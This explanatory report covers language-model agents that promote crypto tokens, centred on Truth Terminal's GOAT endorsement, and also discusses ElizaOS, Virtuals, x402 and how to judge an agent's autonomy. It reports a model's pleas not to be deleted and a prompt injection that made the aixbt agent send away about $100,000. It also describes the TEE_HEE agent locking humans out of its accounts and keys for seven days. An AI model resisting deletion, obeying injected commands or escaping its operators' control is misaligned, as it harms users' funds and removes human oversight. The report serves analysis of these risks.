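# Autonomous crypto agents that move asset prices through social media

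## Tokens, wallets and language-model agents

Autonomous crypto agents are programs, built on language models, that run social media accounts and hold or promote tokens, the tradeable units whose ownership a blockchain records. Since 2024 some of these accounts have drawn large audiences, and the prices of tokens they praised have moved. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, an account on X whose posts about a joke token called GOAT came before a steep rise in its price in October 2024. People generally agree that a program posts, people buy and a price moves, but disagree about who did what. A person may have picked or edited the post, and buyers may have followed one another rather than the program. A person may even have made the purchases that came from the program's own account. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) surveyed ten investment agents and concluded that public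 transaction records reveal what an agent did "but not who or what initiated the action".

### Ledgers, wallets and keys

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with no bank or company in charge of a master version. It lists transfers, from which anyone can work out what each account holds. When someone submits a new transfer, the computers check that the sender has the funds and the right to spend them. Once enough of them agree, they all add the transfer to their copies, and nobody can delete it.

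This is why a transfer normally cannot be reversed. A bank that has sent money to the wrong account can often recover it, because the bank controls the record. No institution has that power on a blockchain, so the sender gets the tokens back only if the recipient returns them. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes some partial exceptions. Exchanges that swap tokens for ordinary money can refuse a customer, as can companies that keep wallets on their customers' behalf. The issuers of stablecoins, tokens that hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze the coins at a given address, but a memecoin usually has no issuer that can do this.

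The ledger identifies accounts by address, a string of letters and digits, rather than by name. A wallet is an address that holds tokens. Each wallet has a private key, a very long secret number, and anyone who has the key can spend the wallet's tokens. The network checks only that a transfer was signed with the wallet's key, and cannot check who or what used it. *A402* (2026), a proposal for a payment system for agents, says blockchains suit software because they bind assets to keys rather than to a physical identity. A program can sign with a key even though it cannot show a bank a passport. The same property makes claims about "the agent's wallet" hard to check, since a person can keep a copy of the key without leaving a trace.

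Blockchains can also store programs called smart contracts, which hold and move tokens by fixed rules whenever someone calls them. Usually not even the author can change a smart contract after release, so strangers can trade through it without trusting each other, but a fraudulent one can also keep taking money after the fraud is exposed.

### Memecoins and launchpads

A memecoin is a token based on a joke, with a name and a picture but no claim on income or assets. It differs from a share, which entitles its owner to part of a company's profits, and from a stablecoin, which entitles its holder, at least in principle, to a dollar. A memecoin's price depends on attention and on the expectation that later buyers will pay more. A widely read account has an unusual ability to affect that price because there are no earnings for sceptics to judge it against.

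Making a token used to take some programming, and the creator had to put up money to create a market for it. Launchpads removed both requirements. On Pump.fun, a site that opened on the Solana blockchain in January 2024, the creator enters a name, a short ticker symbol and an image. The site's smart contracts then create a fixed supply of the token and immediately offer it for sale at a price that rises as people buy, following a preset formula called a bonding curve. If enough money comes in, trading moves to a liquidity pool, a smart contract that anyone can buy from or sell to. Launching a token this way takes minutes and costs very little. Nobody vets the token or asks who made it, and a stranger can launch one about somebody else's agent without the operator's consent, as happened with GOAT.

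### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it can write "buy 100 dollars' worth of this token" but cannot buy anything. It becomes an agent when a fairly ordinary program runs it in a loop. In each round, the program gives the model recent messages, a wallet balance, the time, some instructions and a list of available actions, called tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and the details of the action. The program then carries out the action and adds the outcome to the text for the next round.

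ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building such agents. Its developers' paper, *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025), describes a "character file" in which the operator writes the agent's background, traits and posting style and chooses the underlying model. Components called providers supply fresh information, such as market data and wallet details; one built-in provider uses recent messages to calculate how bored the agent should be. Actions are the agent's tools, which include placing buy and sell orders. Evaluators run afterwards and extract facts for long-term memory. If a follower asks about a new token, for example, the providers fetch its price and the agent's holdings, the model chooses between replying, buying and doing nothing, and an evaluator may store the token's name. The paper calls these agents autonomous, which is compatible with its emphasis that every part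 of the software is "under the full control of its user".

Older trading software follows rules that a person fixed in advance, such as selling if the price falls by five per cent. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, distinguishes agents from such bots because agents use a language model to assess conditions before they act, though Wu adds that most have spending limits and a list of approved actions. The difference matters here because a language model, unlike a price rule, can respond to jokes and rumours and write new ones.

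An agent's posting tool sends text to a social media platform through the platform's programming interface, using the account's credentials. ElizaOS (2025) reported in its December notes that its X plugin no longer let developers log in with a browser's saved session. It added that some developers were looking at other platforms because official access reportedly cost around $200 a month. X can therefore block an agent's access to its audience, but not to its wallet.

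The payment tool prepares a transfer or trade and has it signed with the private key. The builders' guide for Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase launched, warns against letting a model generate and keep its own key, because the key then appears in the conversation text, where logs and intermediary software can expose it. It is safer to keep the key in a separate service that signs the transactions the model requests without revealing the key to it. But an agent that reads public replies and can spend money is still open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the model takes for an instruction. The service will sign the resulting transfer even if the key is secure.

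### The software in use in late 2026

ElizaOS started in October 2024 as the code behind ai16z, a fund that its makers presented as run by an agent, and took its present name in January 2025. Its documentation lists more than 90 plugins, covering X, Discord, Telegram and the main blockchains. Trading is optional, as Yu and colleagues point out, so plenty of ElizaOS agents cannot trade. ElizaOS also offered promotion tools from early on. Marino and Juels cite a ready-made "Token Launcher" agent that creates memecoins, manages their liquidity and runs viral campaigns for them. ElizaOS (2026) reported in April that its founder, Shaw Walters, was closing the company behind the code, with its treasury heading towards zero. In August, after the project had handed its remaining funds to token holders who had sued it, Walters declared the token "dead", according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder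 declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026). The code remains an open-source project that anyone may copy and run, so agents built on it do not depend on the company's survival.

Virtuals Protocol combines a launchpad with services for agents. A creator can set up an agent there and launch an agent token, which appeals to buyers because of its link to that agent. Yu and colleagues counted more than 17,000 agents launched on it by September 2025. Issuing a token has become optional as the company has moved into wallets, payment cards and a system through which agents hire one another. According to Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026*, a consumer guide that earns commission on some of its links, the standard route as of October charged 1% on each trade in an agent's token and normally passed 70% of that to the creator, while buyers got no automatic share in a company,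 its software or its revenue. Tiger Research's *Virtuals Protocol*, an admiring account, describes a wallet whose human owner has the final say and can require manual approval of every transaction.

AgentKit is Coinbase's toolkit for giving an agent a wallet, but it does not supply the agent's personality or posts. According to Coinbase, developers can add it to an existing framework, such as ElizaOS, to let an agent make transfers, swap tokens and deploy smart contracts on Solana or any Ethereum-compatible network. In February 2026, Coinbase added a simpler product. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) presents it as a wallet for any agent, with spending caps per session and per transaction and with the keys kept away from the model. Coinbase now recommends that developers who only want to give an agent a wallet start with this product, and keeps AgentKit as the broader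 toolkit. Base also points builders to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and extend with plugins.

x402 is a standard for paying inside an ordinary web request. Its name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers set aside in 1997 and hardly anyone used, because, as Visa explains, fixed card fees made payments of a few cents pointless. Under x402 a program asks a server for some data or computing time, and the server returns code 402 with a price. The program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, sends the payment to the blockchain and covers the network's fee. Coinbase developed the standard and handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation (2026), which began operating in July with 40 members, among them Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe.

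In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) traced about $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025, across nearly 199 million transactions. Hodge then removed payments that accounts made to themselves and other suspect flows, which left $25.62 million. Of that, between 0.6% and 7.5%, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. The tests are rough. Hodge treated varied prices as a sign of an agent, and acknowledges that this misses agents that repeatedly buy the same service.

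Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, instead checked whether money ever left the group of linked wallets it started in. On Base, over 280 days to June 2026, they classed 21% of 136.7 million payments as fictitious and another 64% as internal to such a group. Some of the internal payments may be a wallet company's legitimate bookkeeping. Even so, the transaction counts that promoters cite provide almost no evidence of agent activity. They are also a poor measure of memecoin trading, since an agent doesn't need x402 to swap tokens on an exchange.

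### Trading bots, bot networks and agents that promote

News reports use "bot" and "agent" loosely, which obscures the distinct problem posed by agents with a social media audience, whose followers may buy because the agent did. A trading bot only trades. It can move a price through the size of its orders, but it has no audience to influence. Typical examples are Hummingbot and Freqtrade, which people run on their own computers and which Yu and colleagues left out of their survey.

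A bot network is a set of accounts, often hundreds under one controller, that only post, repeating a message to make it look popular. Language models have made the messages easier to vary. The controller, or a client who pays for the service, may well own the token being promoted. The accounts themselves usually lack a personality that people follow or a wallet that people watch.

This report covers agents that post about a token and also hold it or benefit from it, whether or not they trade. Their endorsements directly affect their own wealth, and followers who see an agent's wallet may take its holdings as a further reason to buy. A definition that required trading would leave out the best-known cases. Yu and colleagues examined ten projects, of which only three actively traded with pooled funds. They classed Truth Terminal under investment advice, along with AIXBT, an account that comments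 on the crypto market and has its own token.

The benefit can also go to the operator instead of the agent's wallet, and it doesn't have to depend on the price rising. Under the Virtuals fee schedule, an agent's creator normally earns $7,000 from a million dollars of trading in the agent's token, whether buyers gain or lose. The subject also includes operators who hold the token in a personal wallet while the agent promotes it. These cases are the hardest to identify because the ledger records addresses, not names, and an agent that appears to own nothing may be promoting a token its operator bought the day before.

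## Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

Truth Terminal grew out of an art project in New Zealand. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, is a performance artist and designer from Wellington who mostly built websites and automated office work. He had no history in crypto, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* quotes him describing himself as "not a crypto person at all". The events that made his bot famous took place over about eight months, from March to November 2024, and the account that most people heard contains several errors.

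### Infinite Backrooms

In early 2024 Ayrey was spending his evenings talking to Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's newly released AI model. He raised subjects such as sex and consciousness and pressed the model to go further than its usual answers. *Slop World*, from Mike Solana's newsletter Pirate Wires, describes how he automated the hobby to get his evenings back by having two copies of Claude talk to each other endlessly. One copy's prompt was full of talk about self-awareness, and the other's made it imitate a computer's command line, a trick people were using at the time to get models to drop their helpful-assistant manner. Ayrey also had the script tell both copies that a person was watching and would step in if things went too far, but he never stepped in.

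On 19 March Ayrey opened a website for the transcripts, Infinite Backrooms, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. It collected about 9,000 conversations, and Ayrey estimates that a third of them drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas. One produced a mock scripture that treated "goatse" as a divine revelation. Goatse is an obscene photograph that pranksters have tricked people into opening since 1999. Two AIs wrote the text, but Walker notes in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, a BBC feature from October 2025, that Ayrey's goading helped. In April Ayrey and another copy of Claude turned the joke into a research paper, *When AIs Play God(se)*, about religions that language models make up.

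Accounts of the next step conflict. According to a widely read reconstruction of the case, Ayrey fine-tuned Claude, meaning he trained it further to change its internal settings. According to a correction below that text, he only prompted it, partly with material that other copies of Claude had written. The correction is more plausible because Ayrey says he was using Anthropic's ordinary developer interface.

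Ayrey fine-tuned Llama 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download and alter. According to the reconstruction, the training material included about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations and the mock paper. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey told Agnew that it was "maybe 500 megabytes". Both figures can be right only if the conversations averaged about a megabyte each, roughly the length of two novels, so one may well be a garbled version of the other. The material also included Ayrey's private chats with Claude, which he had used as a diary. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch article from December 2024, lists business plans, old traumas and help for friends on psychedelics among the contents.

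Ayrey had wanted a copy of himself that could keep Claude company. By his account in *Slop World*, a coding mistake gave far too much weight to moments when something he said made Claude refuse. The mistake was at least partly responsible for the model's much-admired personality, which was crude, attention-seeking and fixated on goatse. The model also produced pleas not to be deleted.

### The account and the grant

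The model's account on X, @truth_terminal, first posted on 17 June 2024. The model typed commands into a simulated terminal, including one for posting, and Ayrey had to approve its posts before they went out. The account didn't mention goatse for almost three weeks. On 5 July it announced that it was switching its main information source from X to a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive humour. Within about three days it was writing about a coming "Goatse Singularity", and it kept to the theme from then on.

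Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had started following the account. On 8 July he posted a call to free it, and a public negotiation followed. According to Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become…*, the bot posted requests for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for Ayrey. It also posted a plan, quoted in Squiffs's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, for a token that only people who had engaged enough with the account could buy.

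Andreessen gave a single unconditional grant of 0.86643115 bitcoin, then worth just over $50,000. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the transfer to 9 July. Ayrey told Walker that Andreessen first got in touch privately to check that the bot was really autonomous. Protos is more sceptical, saying that Andreessen knew he was giving money to a man in New Zealand and that both men played up the story of a machine for their audience. The bitcoin's later movements don't settle the matter. Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet soon passed most of the money through a series of other wallets, with no clear sign that the software was involved.

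The grant probably mattered more for the attention it brought than for the money. The Information says the account had only a few dozen followers before Andreessen found it, and a text the bot wrote shortly after the grant mentions 8,500. Many of the newcomers were traders. People heard talk of a future token and replied to the account constantly in the hope of qualifying for it, and Blockworks describes hundreds of opportunists pitching their own tokens to the bot over the following months. By October, the bot therefore already had an audience waiting for it to name something they could buy.

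### The night of 10 October

At 10.11 pm on 10 October 2024, the account posted about a fictional species called Goatseus Maximus. At 11.17 pm a stranger replied with a link to a new token of the same name, ticker GOAT, which someone had made on the launchpad Pump.fun. CoinGecko's price-tracking page, *Goatseus Maximus*, identifies the creator only by the user name EZX7c1.

Two hours later, at 1.16 in the morning, Ayrey asked the bot directly whether it endorsed the token and whether it would buy any. At 1.28 the bot answered that it endorsed the token.

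Ayrey later told Walker that he put the question several times and looked through the model's alternative answers, which he calls branches. Nearly all of them were endorsements, so he approved the post. The Information reported that the bot promoted the token without any prompting from Ayrey, which is hard to reconcile with his account. Squiffs describes early buyers also coaxing the bot to discuss GOAT until it posted a formal endorsement, which called the token "a funny meme that has people excited". When some users objected, Ayrey conceded that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and said he would rethink how the bot handled mentions. If the model's input was already full of people promoting coins, the agreement across branches is weaker evidence of a settled preference.

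### The popular version

A post by an account called AISafetyMemes spread the story beyond crypto on Tuesday 15 October. The account claimed that Andreessen had sent bitcoin to an AI agent to help it "escape into the wild", and that the agent had now spawned a token worth $150 million.

Neither the bot nor Ayrey created GOAT, as Ayrey said. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the wallet-tracking firm Arkham, reports that Andreessen denied owning the token or having any connection to it. The notes for *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), from the podcast of Andreessen's firm, also attribute GOAT to an anonymous developer. According to the notes, the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, but the bot had already pitched one during the grant negotiation, before any money arrived.

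The $150 million figure also misled people. It was GOAT's market capitalisation, the last price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, and almost all of those tokens belonged to other people. Ettinger quotes a sceptic who valued the bot's wallet at $300,000 that Tuesday and pointed out that it held gifts, not profits from trading Andreessen's bitcoin. Blockworks estimated that Ayrey and the bot together held about 0.3% of the GOAT supply, all received as gifts.

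### What GOAT has been worth

GOAT has a supply of almost exactly one billion, so its price in dollars is also its market capitalisation in billions of dollars. *Goatseus Maximus*, a page on the price tracker CoinMarketCap, dates the peak to 17 November 2024, at $1.36. Reported values differ slightly, even for the same day, because the price was changing by the hour and writers recorded it at different times.

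| Date | Reported market capitalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, at launch | $4,000 | Squiffs |
| The first days | $19 million | Squiffs |
| 14 October 2024 | over $150 million | Protos |
| 15 October 2024 | over $225 million | Protos |
| Six days after launch | over $300 million | Arkham |
| Ten days after launch | over $500 million | The Information |
| 17 November 2024 | about $1.36 billion | CoinMarketCap |
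| December 2024 | over $600 million | All Global News |
| October 2025 | about $80 million | Walker |
| April 2026 | $18.9 million | CoinMarketCap |
| Second half of 2026 | $14.1 million | CoinGecko |

Nearly all of the rise came after the endorsement, though that timing doesn't prove the endorsement caused it. The token stayed near its peak only briefly and lost more than half its value within about a month.

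GOAT's latest price is 99% below its high but roughly 700 times its first-day low. CoinGecko recorded 28 times as much daily trading in perpetual futures, contracts that track the token's price, as in GOAT itself. Most of the remaining trading therefore consists of bets on GOAT's price, which do not require owning the token.

### Gifts and Fartcoin

Truth Terminal became rich from donated tokens. After GOAT surged, a user on X prompted the bot to set up a Solana wallet, and it replied with an address. According to Arkham, the bot relied on human help to create the wallet. By mid-October, strangers had sent it 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, and other memecoins that brought the total to $656,000.

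Makers of memecoins often donate many of the coins to whoever inspired them, hoping for a public mention that will raise the price. According to *Slop World*, fans and scammers made thousands of tokens in the bot's honour and constantly posted at it. On 21 October the account briefly endorsed one called Russell, whose price rose 30% within hours. On another occasion it posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's exchanges about crypto.

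Fartcoin was the most important gift Truth Terminal received. Its name came from a brainstorming session that the bot began, and the bot's fans took up the resulting token. All Global News gives Fartcoin a market capitalisation of $1 billion in December 2024, and *Slop World* puts it at $2.4 billion the following month, well above anything GOAT had reached. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal's Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings* describes an investment of $40,000 that grew to $25 million. The percentage is correct, but the bot had invested nothing. Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, describes the tokens as donations, which made the bot Fartcoin's largest holder. On CoinGape's figures, it held close to 3% of the supply, a far larger share than it ever held of GOAT.

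### What the wallet holds

Most of the reported fortune was one joke token, Fartcoin. All Global News puts the wallet at $37.5 million in December 2024, around the time its Fartcoin alone was worth $25 million. Walker gives two different peaks for 2025, $50 million in one paragraph and $66 million in another. All these figures are the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price.

Ayrey could not have raised such sums on an exchange, because an order that large would have driven the price down as it was filled. He sold most of the donated Fartcoin privately to avoid a crash and, by Vasileva's account, moved the rest, then worth over $7.4 million, to a new address. The private sale was made on the condition that the tokens be "held responsibly", according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. The sale shows that part of the paper wealth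 could be turned into real money, but only through a negotiated deal with a willing buyer.

Yu and colleagues, in their survey of investment agents, put Truth Terminal's assets under management at $17,485 on 30 November 2025, far below these millions. Elsewhere in the paper, they calculate assets under management from the balance of a project's treasury wallet.

Falling prices explain only part of the gap. The public wallet held 1.93 million GOAT in October 2024, which would have been worth about $22,400 even at the lowest price CoinGecko records. The survey's total was only $17,485, so either tokens had left the wallet or the survey counted a different one.

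The assets had probably moved. On 29 October 2024 hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote their own memecoin. They did not reach the bot's account or wallets, but Ayrey told Walker that his team afterwards moved the bot's assets to a more secure wallet. Orb's *TruthTerminal Truth Collective Multisig Transaction History*, a page on a site for browsing Solana's ledger, labels one such wallet as the Truth Collective's "multisig", which normally requires several people to approve a payment. Ayrey set up the Truth Collective in early 2025 to own the bot's assets. A count of only the old public wallet would have missed any assets in the multisig.

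Yu and colleagues don't help the reader choose between these explanations. They first list Truth Terminal among projects that publish no address for checking their trades, but elsewhere include it among treasuries whose addresses are known and find it running at a loss. That loss is uncertain too, because their method cannot tell a gift from a purchase. It treats donated tokens as if the wallet had bought them at the price on the day they arrived, so a wallet that paid nothing can show a loss.

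The roughly $40 million is best read as the value, at list prices near the top of the market, of everything strangers had donated, and the $17,485 as what one wallet held a year later. Neither is an estimate of what Truth Terminal's assets are worth today. Nobody seems to have published a 2026 total for all its addresses, and any figure from early 2025 is far out of date given what has happened to GOAT since.

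Truth Terminal's audience has held up better than GOAT's price. The account had 63,400 followers when the story went viral, 113,000 soon afterwards and nearly 250,000 in October 2025. Walker reports that it was then often posting dozens of times a day about forests, goatse, the future of AI and its mixed feelings towards Ayrey. The goals listed on its website included investing in stocks and property, planting a lot of trees and "buying" Marc Andreessen.

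### Ayrey's reading

Ayrey thinks the money is the less interesting part. In a post on 21 October 2024, which IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* reproduces, he described how two AIs talking to each other produced a "maladaptive meme virus", he wrote a joke paper about it, the paper was used to train a language model, and the model started persuading people. In the interview that All Global News retells, he said more generally that stable AI personas can emerge by themselves, fund themselves and spread ideas that affect the world, possibly including ideas no human had thought of. They would get money from memecoins and reach from social media ranking algorithms.

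On this view, the bot may not be the important actor. Ayrey told Agnew he was unsure whether the agent was in the model, in the bot, or in ideas so catchy that strangers felt an urge to make coins about them. He leaned towards the ideas, saying "Our memes have us."

The part of this claim about spreading is fairly well supported, since text that first appeared in a conversation between two models reached hundreds of thousands of people. But the central joke was 25 years old and made by humans, and Ayrey intervened at almost every step of its spread. He goaded the models, noticed the transcript, wrote the paper and built the training set. The models recombined old material, and Ayrey, who had a good eye for what would catch on, selected from what they produced.

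The claim about funding is weaker. Money came in without Ayrey having to design a token or ask traders for donations, which is new for software. But the donors were paying for a chance of publicity, much as they might have paid a human celebrity. People made thousands of tokens in the bot's honour, but *Slop World* names only Fartcoin as having gained from the tactic. Kevin Munger, a political scientist whom Walker interviewed, expects people to use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money". His account explains the same transfers without assuming that memes have purposes of their own.

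Ayrey has since founded a research lab, Upward Spiral, to test whether large numbers of beneficial bots could crowd out harmful ones, the way good bacteria do in the gut. Its first $500,000 came from two venture capital firms and an individual investor.

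## What makes an agent autonomous

In October 2024, descriptions of Truth Terminal contradicted one another. In their podcast notes, Horowitz and Andreessen called it an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its posts independently. Two days before the notes appeared, an X user had written a correction, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), saying that the bot was only "semi-autonomous" and that its creator curated and posted its output. The writers disagreed about the facts, but they also used "autonomous" to cover several kinds of freedom. A program may write all of its posts without having access to money, or it may trade on its own from a wallet that its operator can empty at any time.

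For an agent that promotes tokens, autonomy comes down to four questions:

- Who chooses the words? A model may draft a post, but a person can still pick among drafts, ask again until a better one appears, or block the post.
- Who decides the trades? This means settling what to buy or sell, when and how much. A spending cap limits those decisions without making them.
- Who holds the private key? Anyone who has it can spend the tokens, whatever the model's output.
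- Who can switch the agent off? Someone may be able to stop the program itself, or cut it off from something it needs, such as its X account or the computer it runs on.

An agent can be autonomous in one respect and controlled in others, and each is a matter of degree. An operator who blocks one post in a thousand has much less control over the words than one who picks every post from ten drafts. Marino and Juels use "autonomy" more narrowly, to mean how hard it is to stop an agent's transactions on a blockchain. That depends mostly on who holds the agent's private key and who can shut it down, so an agent could be highly autonomous in this sense even if a person wrote all its posts.

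### Who chose Truth Terminal's words

Ayrey was open about his part in the posts. In mid-July 2024, shortly after Andreessen's grant, he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", in a post that Know Your Meme reproduces. Lazar (2024), a philosopher at the Australian National University who had followed the account since its launch, describes the setup in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*. The model received a limited stream of other people's posts and could write anything in response. Ayrey chose which posts the bot would answer and filtered out racism, but not sexual content.

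Ayrey sounds less involved in Ettinger's version. He had the log-ins but said that he didn't post and had deleted only two posts, both showing the goatse image. The two versions are compatible, because someone who approves posts before they go out will rarely need to delete one, and approving a post is different from writing it.

Ayrey described the selection to Agnew: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts". A language model builds text by repeatedly drawing the next word from a set of probabilities, so the same input can produce many different continuations, or branches. The more the branches differ, the more power the person selecting them has. Suppose 5% of a model's drafts would endorse a certain token. The chance that at least one of twenty drafts endorses it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so an operator who wants an endorsement can probably find one written entirely by the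 model. If 95% of the drafts endorse the token, the operator's choice hardly matters.

If nearly all the branches endorsed GOAT, as Ayrey says, the night of 10 October was close to the 95% case. But only he saw the drafts, and he later had a financial stake in how people explained the endorsement. Lazar reports that by 25 October he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000. These tokens were gifts and may have arrived after the endorsement, so they don't establish a motive for that night, but they did give him a motive when he approved later posts about the token.

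The effects of selection also accumulate. Ayrey told Agnew that he works his way down into "branches of novelty", meaning that the text he picks becomes part of the input for the next round. Choosing among four branches at each of ten steps gives more than a million possible routes through a conversation. A person can therefore strongly influence where the conversation ends up without writing any of the model's lines.

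Ayrey does not seem to have loosened his control over Truth Terminal's words after the GOAT episode. He tightened it on crypto by adding a filter that reduced the bot's exchanges on the subject. In March 2025 he was still holding posts back, and told Pirate Wires about "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". By October 2025 the account was often posting dozens of times a day, which would make careful selection laborious but still possible.

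### Who controlled its money

Truth Terminal had much less freedom with money than with words. Lazar points out that the bot could move funds only through Ayrey, which makes him "the agent's agent", a person who acts for the program after consulting it. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them tokens, but even if a trick had worked, the bot could only have written a message, which Ayrey could ignore. Ettinger reports that in October 2024 Ayrey planned to let the bot see its balance and act on it, but Ettinger could not tell whether the bot used the wallet at all. Its Fartcoin was later sold in a private deal, which Jakobson says Ayrey made and explained. Ayrey may have asked the model first, but the sale still depended on him.

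Ayrey also controlled the key to Truth Terminal's wallet. On 23 October 2024 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, offered the bot its own wallet because Ayrey managed the existing one, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto*. A new wallet would not by itself have changed much, because whoever ran the bot's software could normally have read that wallet's key too.

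Ayrey took a legal route instead. In January 2025 he set up a foundation, apparently the Truth Collective, that according to Pirate Wires lets the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. If several custodians must approve a payment, Ayrey can no longer spend the money alone, but the AI gains no new ability to spend it.

Protos reports that Ayrey modifies the bot's code and could shut it down at any moment. Solana Compass, a guide to the Solana blockchain, adds that the bot does not run on a blockchain and has no smart contract, so stopping it only requires stopping an ordinary program. GOAT and Fartcoin would continue to trade without it.

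### aixbt and ai16z

Truth Terminal's operator, Ayrey, has talked about his role at length, but there is less evidence about aixbt, the market commentator with its own token. The most telling evidence is a theft reported by Marino and Juels, in which an attacker injected a command that made aixbt send away about $100,000 worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Evidently aixbt's software could send a large payment without a person stopping it, while Truth Terminal's could not. The theft doesn't show that aixbt's model was choosing investments, since a program can be able to make payments without being used to trade. It does support human control, since Ayrey's place between the model and the wallet protected Truth Terminal from the same trick.

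The claim to autonomy for ai16z, the fund from which ElizaOS grew, was mainly about trades. The project handed its remaining funds to token holders in 2026, so people had access to the money at least by then. But this doesn't show who picked the trades in the fund's early months. A model could have chosen them all, or it could have suggested trades that a person accepted or ignored.

| | Truth Terminal | aixbt | ai16z's trading agent |
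|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the words? | The model drafts; Ayrey selects and blocks | Presented as the model; unproven | The model, from a character the operator wrote; extent of editing unproven |
| Who decides the trades? | Ayrey, after consulting the model | Software could send funds unaided; who chose ordinary transactions is unproven | Presented as the agent; unproven |
| Who holds the private key? | Ayrey, then human custodians from 2025 | Software could use it; whether people had copies is unproven | People controlled the remaining funds by 2026 |
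| Who can switch it off? | Ayrey | Its operator | Its operator |

### Why outsiders can rarely check

When an agent's wallet spends $1,000 on a new token, the blockchain shows the same validly signed transfer no matter how the decision was made. The model may have chosen the token and the software signed the purchase automatically, the model may have suggested the purchase and a person approved it, or a person may have made the purchase by hand without the model. If the wallet needs several signatures, the transfer shows that several keys were used, but not whether people or programs used them.

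Marino and Juels worry that if nobody can tell agents' blockchain transactions from people's, nobody can measure how much harm agents do. Posts on X pose much the same problem, because readers can't see whether software or a person with the password sent them.

An agent that appears autonomous may have a person secretly controlling it. Nous Research, an AI company, calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside, and uses Truth Terminal as its example. An operator who promises not to interfere, or even to forget the password, can't prove that they kept the promise.

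Traders cared whether the bot was autonomous. Lazar recounts that GOAT first peaked at $0.52, just enough to make the bot's 1.93 million tokens worth $1 million. The price then plummeted because someone took a spelling mistake as a sign that a human was writing the posts. Language models make spelling mistakes too, so the typo didn't show whether a human had written them.

### What sealed hardware can prove

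A trusted execution environment is part of a computer's processor that runs a program in isolation, so even the computer's owner cannot read the program's memory or alter it while it runs. A program inside can generate a private key that no human ever sees. Marino and Juels describe a partnership that lets developers run ElizaOS agents on Oasis, a blockchain network of machines with this hardware. The agents can hold funds and deploy smart contracts from there, and the hardware is meant to stop even the person who runs an agent from copying its key.

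Nous Research has published details of a similar agent, TEE_HEE, which members of its team built with members of Flashbots, a crypto research group. The agent had an Ethereum wallet and an X account, and ran on Intel's version of the hardware. To secure the wallet, the program only had to create a key and never send it out. The X account was harder to secure, since its previous owner could have recovered it in several ways. The builders gave the program the log-in for an email account with no recovery options, and the program changed the password to one it had generated. It then changed the X account's password in the same way, moved the account to that email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every existing session. From then on, it posted every 30 minutes.

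Outsiders can check such an agent through remote attestation. The hardware produces a signed certificate containing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software or its settings. The certificate also records whether the machine's firmware is a version known to be secure, and the name of the X account, which the program adds only after taking control of the account. Anyone can trace the signature to Intel, build the published source code and compare its hash with the one in the certificate. If the hashes match, a genuine Intel chip was running exactly that code when the program took over the account.

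This is far better evidence than an operator's word, but someone has to read the code and make the comparison. The Nous Research post still has "TODO" where it should direct readers to the certificate and the software image, although it links to the fingerprint further down.

Even a successful check does not cover everything the agent depends on. TEE_HEE's model ran outside the sealed hardware, and the program reached it through a commercial service called OpenRouter, which the builders had to trust to return the model's real output. An ElizaOS agent on Oasis has the same weakness if it calls an outside model. The hardware must also be secure, because a flaw that let the owner read the sealed memory would expose the key.

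Attestation can show that no one interfered with an agent after launch, but not that the model had any real choice. The people who write the code and the character file could tell the agent to praise a particular token every hour, and the certificate would still accurately confirm that nobody had tampered with the program. Attestation also doesn't stop strangers from steering the agent with their replies.

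TEE_HEE's builders could also stop it at any time by unplugging the one machine it ran on. For seven days, no person controlled what it wrote or had access to its key. The program then released its passwords so that a person could recover the account. Running an agent across many machines, as Oasis allows, is meant to prevent anyone from stopping it by unplugging just one, but agents that nobody can stop create other problems.

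A lack of attestation doesn't prove that a human controls an AI, so Nous Research goes too far in concluding that an AI without it is "just a sophisticated puppet". Ayrey could have been passing on every post unread, and outsiders know mainly from his own account that he wasn't.

### The sceptics' argument

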